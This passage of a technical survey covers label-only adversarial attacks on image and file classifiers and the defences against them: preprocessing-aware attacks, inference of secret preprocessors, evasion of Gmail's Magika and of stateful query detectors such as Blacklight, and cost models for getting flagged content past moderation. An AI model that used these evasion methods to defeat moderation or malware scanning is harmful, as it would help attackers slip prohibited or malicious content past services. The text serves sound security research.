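Cropping wastes distortion as well as queries, because an unaware attacker also changes the discarded border. The amount is predictable for the crop from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224. If the changes are equally large everywhere, the Euclidean distortion grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the unaware attacker's distortion is larger by a factor of

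√(256² / 224²) = 256 / 224 ≈ 1.14

This predicts a waste of about 14%, and Sitawarin and colleagues measured 8 to 16% across their attacks. The unaware attacker also searches in 31% more dimensions and, by the probe formula, needs 31% more probes for an equally good estimate.

The same calculation works for nearest-neighbour resizing, which shrinks a picture by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. Reducing a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21. By this calculation, unaware attacks should end with 1,024/224, or 4.57, times the distortion of aware ones, and in the study they ended with 4.3 to 4.7 times as much.

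Extra queries do not remove this waste, because the labels do not depend on the discarded pixels. The attacker gets no signal to restore them, and every new batch of random probes adds more noise to them. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA, the attack whose distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries, with budgets from 500 to 50,000. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the unaware version stayed 4.5 to 4.8 times worse than the aware one at every budget. With JPEG compression, the ratio was 1.1 at 500 queries but reached 2.5 beyond 10,000. Early in an attack, the changes are probably large enough to survive compression, so knowing about it helps little.

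### Attacks that take the preprocessor into account

Sitawarin and colleagues built two defence-aware methods on top of existing attacks. For cropping and resizing, the attacker avoids the preprocessor altogether:

1. Shrink or crop the original picture to the size that the classifier uses.
2. Run an ordinary label-only attack on this small picture. The system accepts any size, and a picture that already has the right size passes through unchanged.
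3. Calculate the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the adversarial small picture after preprocessing.

The last step needs no queries. If the input was cropped, the attacker puts the original border back. If it was resized, a standard formula gives the smallest change exactly, because resizing is linear.

This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, because their output can take only certain values, while an ordinary attack makes changes of any size. Here the attacker applies the transformation t to each probe before submitting it. If u is the random change, the difference that reaches the classifier is

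t(x + u) − t(x)

and the attacker averages these differences, with their signs, instead of the original random changes. In the 8-bit example, only the five values that moved would then count. The attacker translates the resulting direction back into a change to the submitted picture, using a smooth approximation of the transformation. At the end, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the original that still gets a wrong label, which takes about ten more queries.

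The main tests used a ResNet-18 classifier, 1,000 ImageNet images and 5,000 queries per image. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA, and tuned each attack separately for each preprocessor. The table shows the average distortion for untargeted HopSkipJump and targeted QEBA.

| Preprocessor | HopSkipJump, unaware | HopSkipJump, aware | QEBA, unaware | QEBA, aware |
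|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

The sevenfold increase in distortion that the study emphasises, to 28.5, is for HopSkipJump with default settings behind nearest-neighbour resizing. Tuning alone reduced the distortion to 16.5, and knowledge of the preprocessor reduced it to 3.7. Behind the same resizing, distortion also fell from 21.2 to 4.7 for the Boundary Attack and from 24.8 to 5.8 for Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT was the weakest of the three untargeted attacks, but with knowledge of the preprocessor it needed far less distortion than HopSkipJump without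 that knowledge.

Bilinear resizing somewhat hinders even an attacker who has full knowledge of it. Each pixel of the resized image is a weighted average of four submitted pixels. To move that average by a given amount, the attacker must make a total change of one to two times that amount, depending on the weights. For a reduction from 1,024 pixels to 224, the typical factor is 1.57 if the changes are spread evenly. In all seven combinations of attack and goal, the aware attacks ended at about 1.6 times the distortion they reached on the network alone, so this part of the increase comes from the preprocessor itself, not from wasted queries.

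The aware attacks also recovered only part of the loss caused by more complicated preprocessors. Against one system that compresses and reconstructs the picture with a neural network, knowledge of the preprocessor reduced HopSkipJump's distortion from 25.1 to 15.8, but QEBA's only from 78.6 to 75.8. When the system resized from 1,024 pixels to 256, cropped to 224 and then rounded to 8 bits, as a real service might, QEBA's distortion fell from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG compression instead of rounding, it fell from 283.1 to 153.7. Sitawarin and colleagues say that their attacks work as well as attacks on the network alone. Their results support this for cropping, nearest-neighbour resizing and 8-bit rounding, but not for these chains. A better attack might recover the rest of the loss.

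Both sides of the comparison also benefit from tuning that would take a real attacker extra queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tried about five settings per attack and reported the best, without counting those queries. For aware HopSkipJump against JPEG at quality 60, the default setting gave 22.2 and the best one 1.5. An attacker who plans to alter many pictures can spread the queries needed to find good settings over all of them.

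### Why JPEG can help an informed attacker

Untargeted HopSkipJump needed a distortion of 3.6 against the network alone, but its compression-aware version needed only 1.5 against the same network behind JPEG compression at quality 60. Adding compression as a defence may therefore make a system easier to attack. As JPEG quality fell from 100 to 80 to 60, the distortion needed by the aware attack fell from 2.8 to 2.3 to 1.5. The unaware attack needed 3.5, 8.9 and 9.2, so heavier compression appeared to protect the system better when tested only with that attack.

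Rounding can enlarge a small change. With 4-bit rounding, the permitted levels are 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel value of 93 becomes 85 and a value of 94 becomes 102. A one-step change by the attacker therefore changes the classifier's input by 17. The same thing can happen with JPEG, which rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values, and lower quality settings widen the gaps between levels. An attacker who knows the levels can look for values that a small change would move to the next level, while an attacker who doesn't know them finds such values only by chance and adds distortion through many changes that rounding cancels.

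Compression also moves some pictures closer to the boundary before anyone attacks them. Evans and colleagues took 100 correctly classified pictures and examined a two-dimensional slice of the inputs around each one, defined by one direction that raises the network's error and one random direction. They altered each picture before compressing it, as Sitawarin and colleagues did in their tests. As they reduced the JPEG quality from 95 to 10, the true class occupied less of the slice and the average margin fell.

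The paper's attack experiments are weaker evidence on this point because the attacker follows gradients and alters the picture after compression, which an outsider who submits files to a service cannot do. The paper also gives two figures, 23.4% and 10.0%, for a network's accuracy under the same one-step attack without compression, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The advantage doesn't extend to every attack. In targeted attacks behind JPEG at quality 60, aware HopSkipJump did better than against the network alone (25.1 instead of 32.2), but QEBA did slightly worse (21.0 instead of 19.1). With 4-bit rounding, both did worse than against the network alone. A targeted attack needs a larger and more specific change, and coarse rounding probably prevents some of the necessary adjustments.

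*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to reduce the accuracy cost of defences such as JPEG. The operator first classifies the picture normally and applies the defence only if the highest score is below a threshold. Most ordinary pictures get a high score, so they aren't transformed. On the decision boundary, the top two scores are equal, so neither can exceed 0.5. Any threshold above 0.5 therefore keeps the defence active where a label-only attacker has to search.

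Zimmer and colleagues tested the idea with JPEG and two randomised defences. They report that robustness against SurFree improved by up to 34% across these defences, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, neither SurFree nor PopSkipJump, the other attack they used, accounts for JPEG compression. An attacker who knows that the system compresses every picture near the boundary can use that knowledge there, just as they could against a system that compresses every picture.

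### Identifying the preprocessor from labels

Even if an operator keeps the preprocessor secret, an attacker can identify it through the same invariance that wastes queries. Two pictures that become identical after preprocessing must get the same label, so the attacker can guess a preprocessor, construct pictures that it would make identical, and check whether the labels agree.

Most pictures are useless for this check, because a small change would not alter their label anyway. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore first construct an unstable pair, two pictures that differ by one step in a single pixel value but get different labels. The attacker starts with two pictures that have different labels and mixes them, taking each pixel at random from one or the other. The mixture replaces whichever picture has the same label, which halves the number of differing pixels. The attacker repeats this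 until only one pixel differs, then halves the difference in its value in the same way. This takes about 40 queries.

Next, the attacker works offline with a guessed preprocessor, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels. The attacker makes many random one-step changes to each picture in the pair, keeping only those that leave the guessed preprocessor's output unchanged, and then submits the two altered pictures. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so the two labels must still differ. If the guess is wrong, the changes reach the classifier, and at least one picture is likely to cross the boundary. The attacker repeats the test until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

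Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, whose website lets users run published models. They sampled ten models for each experiment and checked the results against the models' published settings.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common sizes and methods | 49 |
| Centre crop of any size | 52 |
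| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

Identifying a crop takes few queries because the attacker can use binary search. If the guessed crop keeps more of the picture than the real one, every change falls in the discarded border and the labels stay the same, so the attacker tries a smaller crop. Binary search doesn't work for arbitrary resizing, so the attacker has to test sizes one at a time. Even so, 632 queries is about an eighth of the 5,000 that the study allowed per picture, and the attacker needs them only once per system. If the system applies several transformations, the attacker can identify them in turn by treating the later ones as part of the classifier.

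The method identifies only preprocessors that the attacker thinks to test. Most image systems use standard software with a few common settings, so there are few to test. An unusual transformation invented by the operator would be harder to identify, though it might also reduce accuracy or require retraining.

### Defences against image-scaling attacks

Resizing was already the target of a different kind of attack, the image-scaling attack, which alters a large picture so that it turns into an entirely different one when the system shrinks it. A person looking at the upload might see a cat, while the classifier receives a picture of a truck. In 2020, *Adversarial Preprocessing* traced the weakness to the way common scaling methods combine filtering with the removal of pixels. Many of these methods give most of the weight to a few pixels, so an attacker can control the small picture by changing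 only those.

The same work proposed two filters that clean the picture before scaling. One replaces each vulnerable pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and the other with a randomly chosen neighbour. *Decamouflage* (2020) argued that such filters degrade the picture and proposed three ways to detect an attack instead. The system can shrink the picture and enlarge it again to see whether it changes, apply a filter that reveals the hidden pixels, or look for unusual peaks in the picture's frequencies.

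In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) tested all five defences against an attacker who hides a small adversarial change, rather than a whole picture, in the heavily weighted pixels. They modified HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT to draw each random change at the classifier's input size and then convert it to a change in the large picture. The attacker sees only labels and must first identify the scaling method, which takes hundreds of queries.

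They used 1,000 ImageNet images of 672 by 672 pixels, which the system shrank to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. They divided the distortion of the large images by three, the scaling ratio, to account for their extra pixels. The table shows the median results for HopSkipJump.

| System | Attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Ordinary | 1.78 | 0.94 |
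| With scaling | Unaware | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| With scaling | Aware | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| With median filter and scaling | Unaware | 6.01 | 2.31 |
| With median filter and scaling | Aware | 1.24 | 0.68 |

The median filter seriously hindered the unaware attack. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker keeps raising the middle one. The median rises from 2 to 3 and then stops, so any further distortion has no effect on the classifier's input. Gao and colleagues solved this by estimating how the output would change if the filter took a weighted average, which spreads the change over several neighbouring pixels. The median filter works against ordinary image-scaling attacks because they require large jumps in value, and the attacker has to alter many pixels in each neighbourhood to produce one. An adversarial change needs only a small shift, so the attacker can alter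 fewer pixels.

How badly the median filter failed depends on how distortion is measured. Gao and colleagues divide the distortion by three, and by that measure the aware attack at 10,000 queries needed less distortion than the attack on the network alone, 1.24 compared with 1.78. Without the division, as Sitawarin and colleagues measure it, the aware attack's distortion is 3.72, about twice that of the attack on the network alone, so the filter still makes the attacker change more in total. Gao and colleagues' measure is the better guide to what a person would notice, because the same total distortion is fainter when it is spread over more pixels.

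The three detection methods failed because the changes were too small. Distortion scores for attacked and ordinary pictures overlapped, and the attacked pictures had none of the frequency peaks that the detector relies on. Only the random filter withstood the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the filter giving every pixel in a neighbourhood equal weight on average, which leaves no heavily weighted pixels in which to hide a change. Area scaling has the same property because it averages all the pixels in each block equally, and it is deterministic. They recommend building such a method into the system rather than adding a filter. This removes the weakness in the scaling step, but an attacker can still target the classifier itself.

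Gao and colleagues also attacked a commercial image-analysis service from Tencent, using 100 pictures and 3,000 queries per picture, which cost $1.18 per picture. Within a scaled distortion of 2.0, the ordinary attack succeeded on 21.8% of pictures and the scaling-aware attack on 51.7%. These figures are rough, because the ordinary attack's median distortion rose from 6.64 at 2,000 queries to 7.42 at 3,000, and more queries should never make the best result worse. The difference between the two attacks was nevertheless large at every query budget.

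### Altered preprocessing in a production file classifier

Preprocessing can also make a deployed classifier differ from a public copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types. Gmail sends each attachment to a malware scanner for its type, so an attacker who disguises the type can get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner. Google had published the same network it used in Gmail. With full access to it, the researchers could fool it in 90% of cases by changing at most 13 bytes, while keeping the files usable.

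Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues tested a version that reads bytes from slightly different, secret positions. Changes calculated on a substitute network that used other positions fooled this version much less often. However, an attacker can train many substitutes with random positions and look for changes that fool all of them. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90%. The attacker can also submit files with shifted contents and use the returned labels to narrow down the positions, much as attackers identify image preprocessors. This reduces the number of substitutes needed.

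They then developed a preprocessor with far more possible variants. Before classification, the system scrambles each 16-byte block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The developer trains the network on files scrambled with that key. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it considerably. The extra processing took less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

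Nasr and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer from substitute networks, but did not test label-only search. They acknowledge that an attacker who can make many queries can still get past the defence, and report that attacking the deployed network directly works better than transferring an attack to it. Encryption also lacks the invariance that wastes queries in image systems, because it is reversible and never turns two different blocks of bytes into the same block. An attacker who searches using the deployed classifier's answers doesn't need the key, because the system encrypts every file before answering.

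## Limiting which queries are answered, 2019 to 2026

A system that transforms images still answers every query, so an attacker who accounts for the transformation can keep searching. An operator can instead examine the queries together and stop answering when they look like parts of one search.

### The trail a search leaves

Because each label carries so little information, HopSkipJump needs large batches of probes, which grow from 100 in the first round to more than 600 by the fortieth. Each batch starts only a short step from the last, so a full attack consists mostly of near-identical images clustered around a slowly moving boundary point.

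Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting attacks by looking for queries that are unusually close together. They concentrated on label-only attacks and suspected that attackers who see scores would be harder to detect. *Blacklight* later reported that, on ImageNet, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

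### A history for each account

The 2019 detector keeps a separate history for each user and checks every new query in three steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts the picture into a signature of 256 numbers.
2. The system finds the 50 most similar signatures among the user's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the system cancels the account and clears its history.

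Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to give similar signatures to shifted, rotated or brightened versions of the same photograph, and different signatures to different photographs. Comparing distances between pixel values would work poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its values. With signatures, the operator also doesn't need to store users' pictures.

The threshold was set so that submitting the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order would trigger false alarms on 0.1% of the images. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the system can't react until that many queries have arrived. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours.

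In targeted tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack always succeeded, after an average of 14,720 queries, but the detector caught it 288 times, so an attacker would need nearly 300 accounts to alter one picture. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the same detector to attacks that make a model perform a different task, the detector can react at most once in 51 queries. Dividing 14,720 by 51 gives 288.6, so it reacted almost every time it could.

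The Blacklight paper later criticised the detector for catching less than 2% of attack queries. The detector can flag at most one query in 51, so that figure doesn't mean that the encoder failed to recognise the rest. The paper's more serious finding is that attackers who opened a new account after each ban succeeded as often as they did without the detector, so the protection depends on how much an account costs.

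Storing the signatures costs little. Each takes 512 bytes, and a user who queried Google's image service at its maximum rate for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of them, which Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 would cost 14 cents a month to store. Searching the signatures can be slow, because the time grows with their number. Blacklight's designers measured 12 seconds per new query with a million queries in one account.

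False alarms are a bigger problem when each one gets a user banned. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who submits thousands of pictures could expect several bans. The rate would be lower for a short history because it contains fewer possible matches, but Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a stricter setting.

### Blacklight's shared store

Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so it doesn't matter which account sent it. It works as follows:

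1. The system adds a secret random offset to each pixel value and sorts the results into bands 50 steps wide on the 0–255 scale. Most small changes disappear. This copy is only for the comparison, and the classifier still receives the original picture.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
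3. It converts each run into a hash, a number from which an outsider can't work out the run. The 50 highest hashes form the picture's fingerprint.
4. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, the system refuses to answer.

Keeping the 50 highest hashes gives a repeatable random sample, so two pictures with mostly the same runs will share most of those hashes.

Blacklight's designers tested it against eight attacks on four classifiers, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries when the system refused every query it detected. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected 97.1% of HopSkipJump's queries, with the first detection after 7 queries. It detected 64.4% of queries from the Boundary Attack, which takes longer to approach the original picture, with the first detection after 25. If the system refused 97.1% of 100,000 queries, it would still answer 2,900, more than twice the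 1,205 that HopSkipJump needed on average without the defence. The attack still failed, probably because Blacklight answers queries that differ from earlier ones and refuses the closely spaced queries that the attacker needs.

A fingerprint is 1,600 bytes, about three times the size of a signature in the 2019 system, so a million queries need roughly 2 gigabytes. But the system looks up hashes directly instead of comparing every pair of pictures, so the time per query stays at 4 to 8 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 however many fingerprints it stores. The classifier itself takes about 50 milliseconds. The operator can empty the store once a day to save space. The designers estimated that a HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10 would then take about three years, so the defence in effect limits the attacker to roughly one useful answer a day.

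The false-alarm rate depends on what honest users submit. It was below 0.1% on the standard test pictures, 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs, and 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos. For Flickr photographs that shared a search word, it averaged 0.37% and reached 1.01% for "snail". The designers removed exact copies before these tests, including about 1,036 in each set of 80,000 Flickr photographs. A real service would receive such copies too and would need a separate check to recognise them. It could then answer them safely, since an attacker learns nothing by submitting the same picture twice to a classifier that always gives the same answer.

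### Using scores to rule out false alarms

A security camera sends a classifier long runs of similar pictures without attacking it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's scores, also called soft labels, to try to distinguish such runs from attacks. The operator can use these scores even if users see only labels.

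Lee and colleagues' system first groups similar queries with a method close to Blacklight's, but with wider bands of 80 steps and some random rounding. The matching can be lenient because a second check follows. On ImageNet, the system samples 75 runs from each picture and requires just over 7 matches. Once a group contains 15 queries, the system takes the class predicted for the first picture and lists that class's score for every picture in the group. It then uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are related to earlier ones. An attacker chooses each step in response to previous answers, so the scores should drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of camera pictures to vary without such a pattern.

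The first 50 queries of various attacks were inserted into a stream of 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera pictures. The table shows averages over five attacks, three of them label-only.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
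| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage system | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false-alarm rates are far higher here than in its designers' tests, mostly because of the camera pictures. The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of honest queries that trigger an alarm, and in another as the share of alarms triggered by honest queries.

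This test used shuffled camera pictures, which would remove any natural drift in the scores. A second test kept them in order and is better evidence for the method. The new system raised no alarm on any of 100 camera sequences, while Blacklight's standard settings raised one on at least 96. But both tests used only the first 50 queries of each attack, so they don't show how much of a long attack the system would catch. HopSkipJump's first batch alone has 100 queries. Queries within a batch don't depend on one another's answers, so the drift must come from the binary searches and the steps between batches.

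The second check also slows detection. The system needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In tests by Blacklight's designers, Blacklight needed 7 to detect HopSkipJump. On streams of about 30,000 queries, the system used up to 7.5 megabytes for matching and 17.9 megabytes for ImageNet scores. Blacklight's fingerprints for that many queries would take 48 megabytes.

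### How spacing affects the search

Two queries go unrecognised only if they differ enough. For Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the required difference follows from the design. With bands 50 steps wide and a random offset, a change of c steps moves a pixel value into another band with probability c/50. A run of 20 values stays the same only if none of them moves, so the share of runs that change is

1 − (1 − c/50)²⁰

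This reaches one half when c is about 1.7 steps, which over 3,072 values is a Euclidean distance of roughly 0.4. When HopSkipJump has reduced the distortion to 0.56, its standard probes are more than a thousand times closer together than that. A distance of 0.4 is nearly as large as the distortion the attacker is trying to reduce, yet it only makes a match with one stored query uncertain, and a store full of probes offers many more chances of a match.

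Wider spacing makes the estimate of the boundary's direction worse because the boundary curves. Suppose that it curves evenly, like part of a sphere of radius R, and that a probe has length ρ. In d dimensions, nearly all of a random probe's length runs along the boundary, and the part that crosses it is typically ρ/√d. Over the same distance, the boundary bends away by about ρ²/(2R). The ratio of the second length to the first is

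a = ρ√d / (2R)

When a is close to zero, half the probes fall on each side, and each label provides a full bit of information. At a = 1, only 16% fall on the rarer side, and a label provides 0.63 bits on average. At a = 2, those figures fall to 2% and 0.16 bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, a reaches 1 when the probe's length is 1/28 of the radius.

HopSkipJump's standard probes are much smaller than they need to be, so an attacker has some room to enlarge them. When Blacklight's designers increased HopSkipJump's spacing setting by up to a million times, the attack's success rate fell to 15%, and they still detected every attack. Chen and colleagues likewise report that the Boundary Attack no longer converged when its steps were large enough to escape their detector. According to Lee and colleagues, attackers who know about the defence have nevertheless succeeded again against several detectors.

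### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A more lenient match catches more widely spaced probes, but it also catches more unrelated pictures. *Blacklight* includes a formula for this. Let N be the number of hashes before sampling, D the number that differ between two pictures, and T the number of shared hashes that a pair must exceed. The chance of detecting the pair is at most

the sum, from k = T + 1 to 50, of C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50)

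where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Measured detection rates were close to this limit. For CIFAR-10, it gives the following values:

| Share of hashes that differ | Detection limit with T = 25 | Detection limit with T = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 25% | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 50% | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 75% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Detection drops abruptly from near-certain to almost none. A detector works well if attack queries fall clearly on one side of its threshold and unrelated pictures on the other. Video frames can fall on the same side as attack queries, so the detector can mistake them for an attack.

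The formula applies to a single pair, but a real system compares each query with every picture it has stored. With a million stored pictures, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of queries requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion per pair, if the comparisons are independent. A threshold that works for a small store may therefore cause too many false alarms in a large one.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, look for limits that apply to more than one detector. Their simplest model rounds each pixel value to a whole number and detects a query if every rounded value matches an earlier one. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each of the d values. If f is the false-alarm rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, they prove that

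detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − f)

The expression raised to the power d is the chance that one value moves by more than half a rounding step, so the power is the chance that all d values do. For 3,072 values, this is practically zero, and the formula permits a detection rate of 100%. But a single changed value is enough to prevent a match in this model, so the same proof supports a stricter limit:

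detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d) × (1 − f)

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the stricter limit is 99.8% for β = 0.1, 82% for β = 0.125 and 7% for β = 0.15. Allowing a false alarm rate of 10% raises the limit for β = 0.15 only to 16%. Coarser rounding has a larger effect because it makes β smaller relative to the rounding step, but it also gives more unrelated pictures the same signature.

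Their second theorem covers any signature that roughly preserves distances. Suppose that the distance between two signatures is always between K₁ and K₂ times the distance between the pictures, and that unrelated pictures are on average M apart. A detector with false-alarm rate f can't set its threshold above K₂M/(1 − f), or it would match too many unrelated pictures. It follows that

detection rate ≤ the chance that a probe is shorter than (K₂/K₁) × M/(1 − f)

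The limit on the right is at least as large as the average distance between unrelated photographs. Practical probes are far shorter, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that catches nearly all of them. It shows that a trade-off must exist for sufficiently long probes, but not that the trade-off matters at the distances attackers use.

Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA. PIHA uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures similar signatures. The researchers measured false alarms with up to a million pictures and detection with noisy copies of 100 pictures. In every setting, detecting more attack queries meant accepting more false alarms. Wider noise made this trade-off worse for the defender, but it also gave the attacker a less useful direction. They demonstrated the effect on the attacker's direction for gradients of the classifier's loss,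 which require scores. For label-only attacks, the evidence for it comes from the curvature argument and the failed attacks with larger steps.

### What flagged queries cost

Operators of moderated websites already penalise flagged queries without comparing them with earlier queries. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as c₁ × the number of all queries + c₂ × the number of flagged queries, where c₁ is the cost of any query and c₂ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

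Suppose that an attack takes 10,000 queries, that the system flags half of them, and that every ten flags lead to a ban. The 5,000 flags use up 500 accounts. If an account costs $1, then c₂ is 10 cents. At $1.50 per thousand queries, Google's price in 2019 according to Chen and colleagues, the total is

$0.0015 × 10,000 + $0.10 × 5,000 = $15 + $500 = $515

Flagged queries account for 97% of this. The 2019 history-based detector bans at most one account every 51 queries, so an attacker would lose at most about 196 accounts over the same 10,000 queries. An attacker can therefore lose more accounts to an ordinary moderation rule than to a specialised detector, but only when the attacker starts from a prohibited picture and needs the system to accept it.

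Standard attacks make many flagged queries because, where the boundary is flat, about half of all random probes land on the side the attacker is trying to leave. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many queries attacks needed on ImageNet, then redesigned four attacks to make fewer flagged queries. The first four rows below show results for a median Euclidean distortion of 10, and the last row is for a maximum change of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

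| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Reduction in flagged queries after redesign | Increase in unflagged queries after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | – | – |
| Ray search of Cheng and colleagues | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 7.3 times | 352 times |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 1.8 times | 387 times |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 1.6 times | 1,419 times |
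| RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |

Across all tests, the redesigned attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The reduction was largest for the ray search, which originally made the most flagged queries. After the redesign, it made 686, fewer than standard HopSkipJump.

Whether a redesign saves money depends on the ratio of c₂ to c₁. Based on the table, the redesigned RayS makes about 141 fewer flagged queries and only 62 more queries in total, so it saves money at almost any ratio. The redesigned HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flags but adds 1.1 million queries, or some 3,300 for each flag avoided. In the example, a flag costs only 67 times as much as a query, so the redesigned HopSkipJump would be far more expensive than the original.

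Debenedetti and colleagues use the rules of two social networks as of October 2023 to estimate how many ordinary queries a flagged query is equivalent to. Facebook restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten. They conclude that one flagged query counts as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump would be worth using only in part of that range. A daily limit also slows it more than the original. At 2,400 posts a day, one account could make the original's 1,752 queries in a day if bans are ignored, while the redesigned attack would take more than 15 months.

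They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures and allowing changes of up to 32 steps, which are noticeable. The original attack made 225 queries per picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The redesigned attack made 311, and the detector flagged 79. If each account were allowed seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts per picture instead of 25.

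Their cost measure leaves out history-based detection. The redesigned attacks replace flagged queries with longer runs of similar, harmless-looking ones. That trade would be less attractive to an attacker if the operator also used history-based detection, which looks for such runs.

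## Random noise in inputs and answers, 2021 to 2026

An operator can answer every query but make some of the answers unreliable, whereas history-based detection refuses some queries. Label-only attackers assume that a picture always gets the same label, so two pictures with different labels must lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the system draws new random noise for each query, an attacker can't tell whether a label changed because of the probe or the noise.

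### How wrong answers disrupt the search

HopSkipJump begins each round with a binary search between the original picture and one with the wrong label. If the original is at 0, the other picture is at 1 and the boundary is at 0.3, the attacker first queries 0.5, where the label is wrong, so the search should continue between 0 and 0.5. If the system returns the original label by mistake, the attacker searches between 0.5 and 1 instead. Even if every later answer is correct, the search can only return to 0.5, which is 0.2 away from the boundary. The opposite mistake can leave the attacker with a picture that still has its original label.

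If 5% of answers are wrong, an 18-query search on a CIFAR-10 image has a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a 26-query search on an ImageNet photograph has a 74% chance. A wrong answer in the last few queries does little harm, but an earlier one usually leaves the attacker so far from the boundary that HopSkipJump's tiny probes all fall on the same side of it, and the whole batch is wasted.

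Wrong answers also weaken the direction estimate, even when the search has found the boundary. Without noise, each probe contributes about 0.80 on average in the true direction. A wrong answer reverses the sign, so that probe contributes −0.80. If the system flips a fraction e of the answers at random, the average contribution is

0.80 × (1 − e) − 0.80 × e = 0.80 × (1 − 2e)

The sideways components stay as large as before, because they are random whichever sign the attacker gives them. In the analysis by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the number of probes needed for a given cosine is inversely proportional to the square of this average, so the noiseless probe count grows by a factor of

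1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Share of answers flipped | Multiplier | Probes for a cosine of 0.1, 32 × 32 image | Probes for a cosine of 0.1, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 49 | 2,390 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 60 | 2,950 |
| 25% | 4 | 195 | 9,550 |
| 45% | 100 | 4,870 | 239,000 |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and no number of probes is enough.

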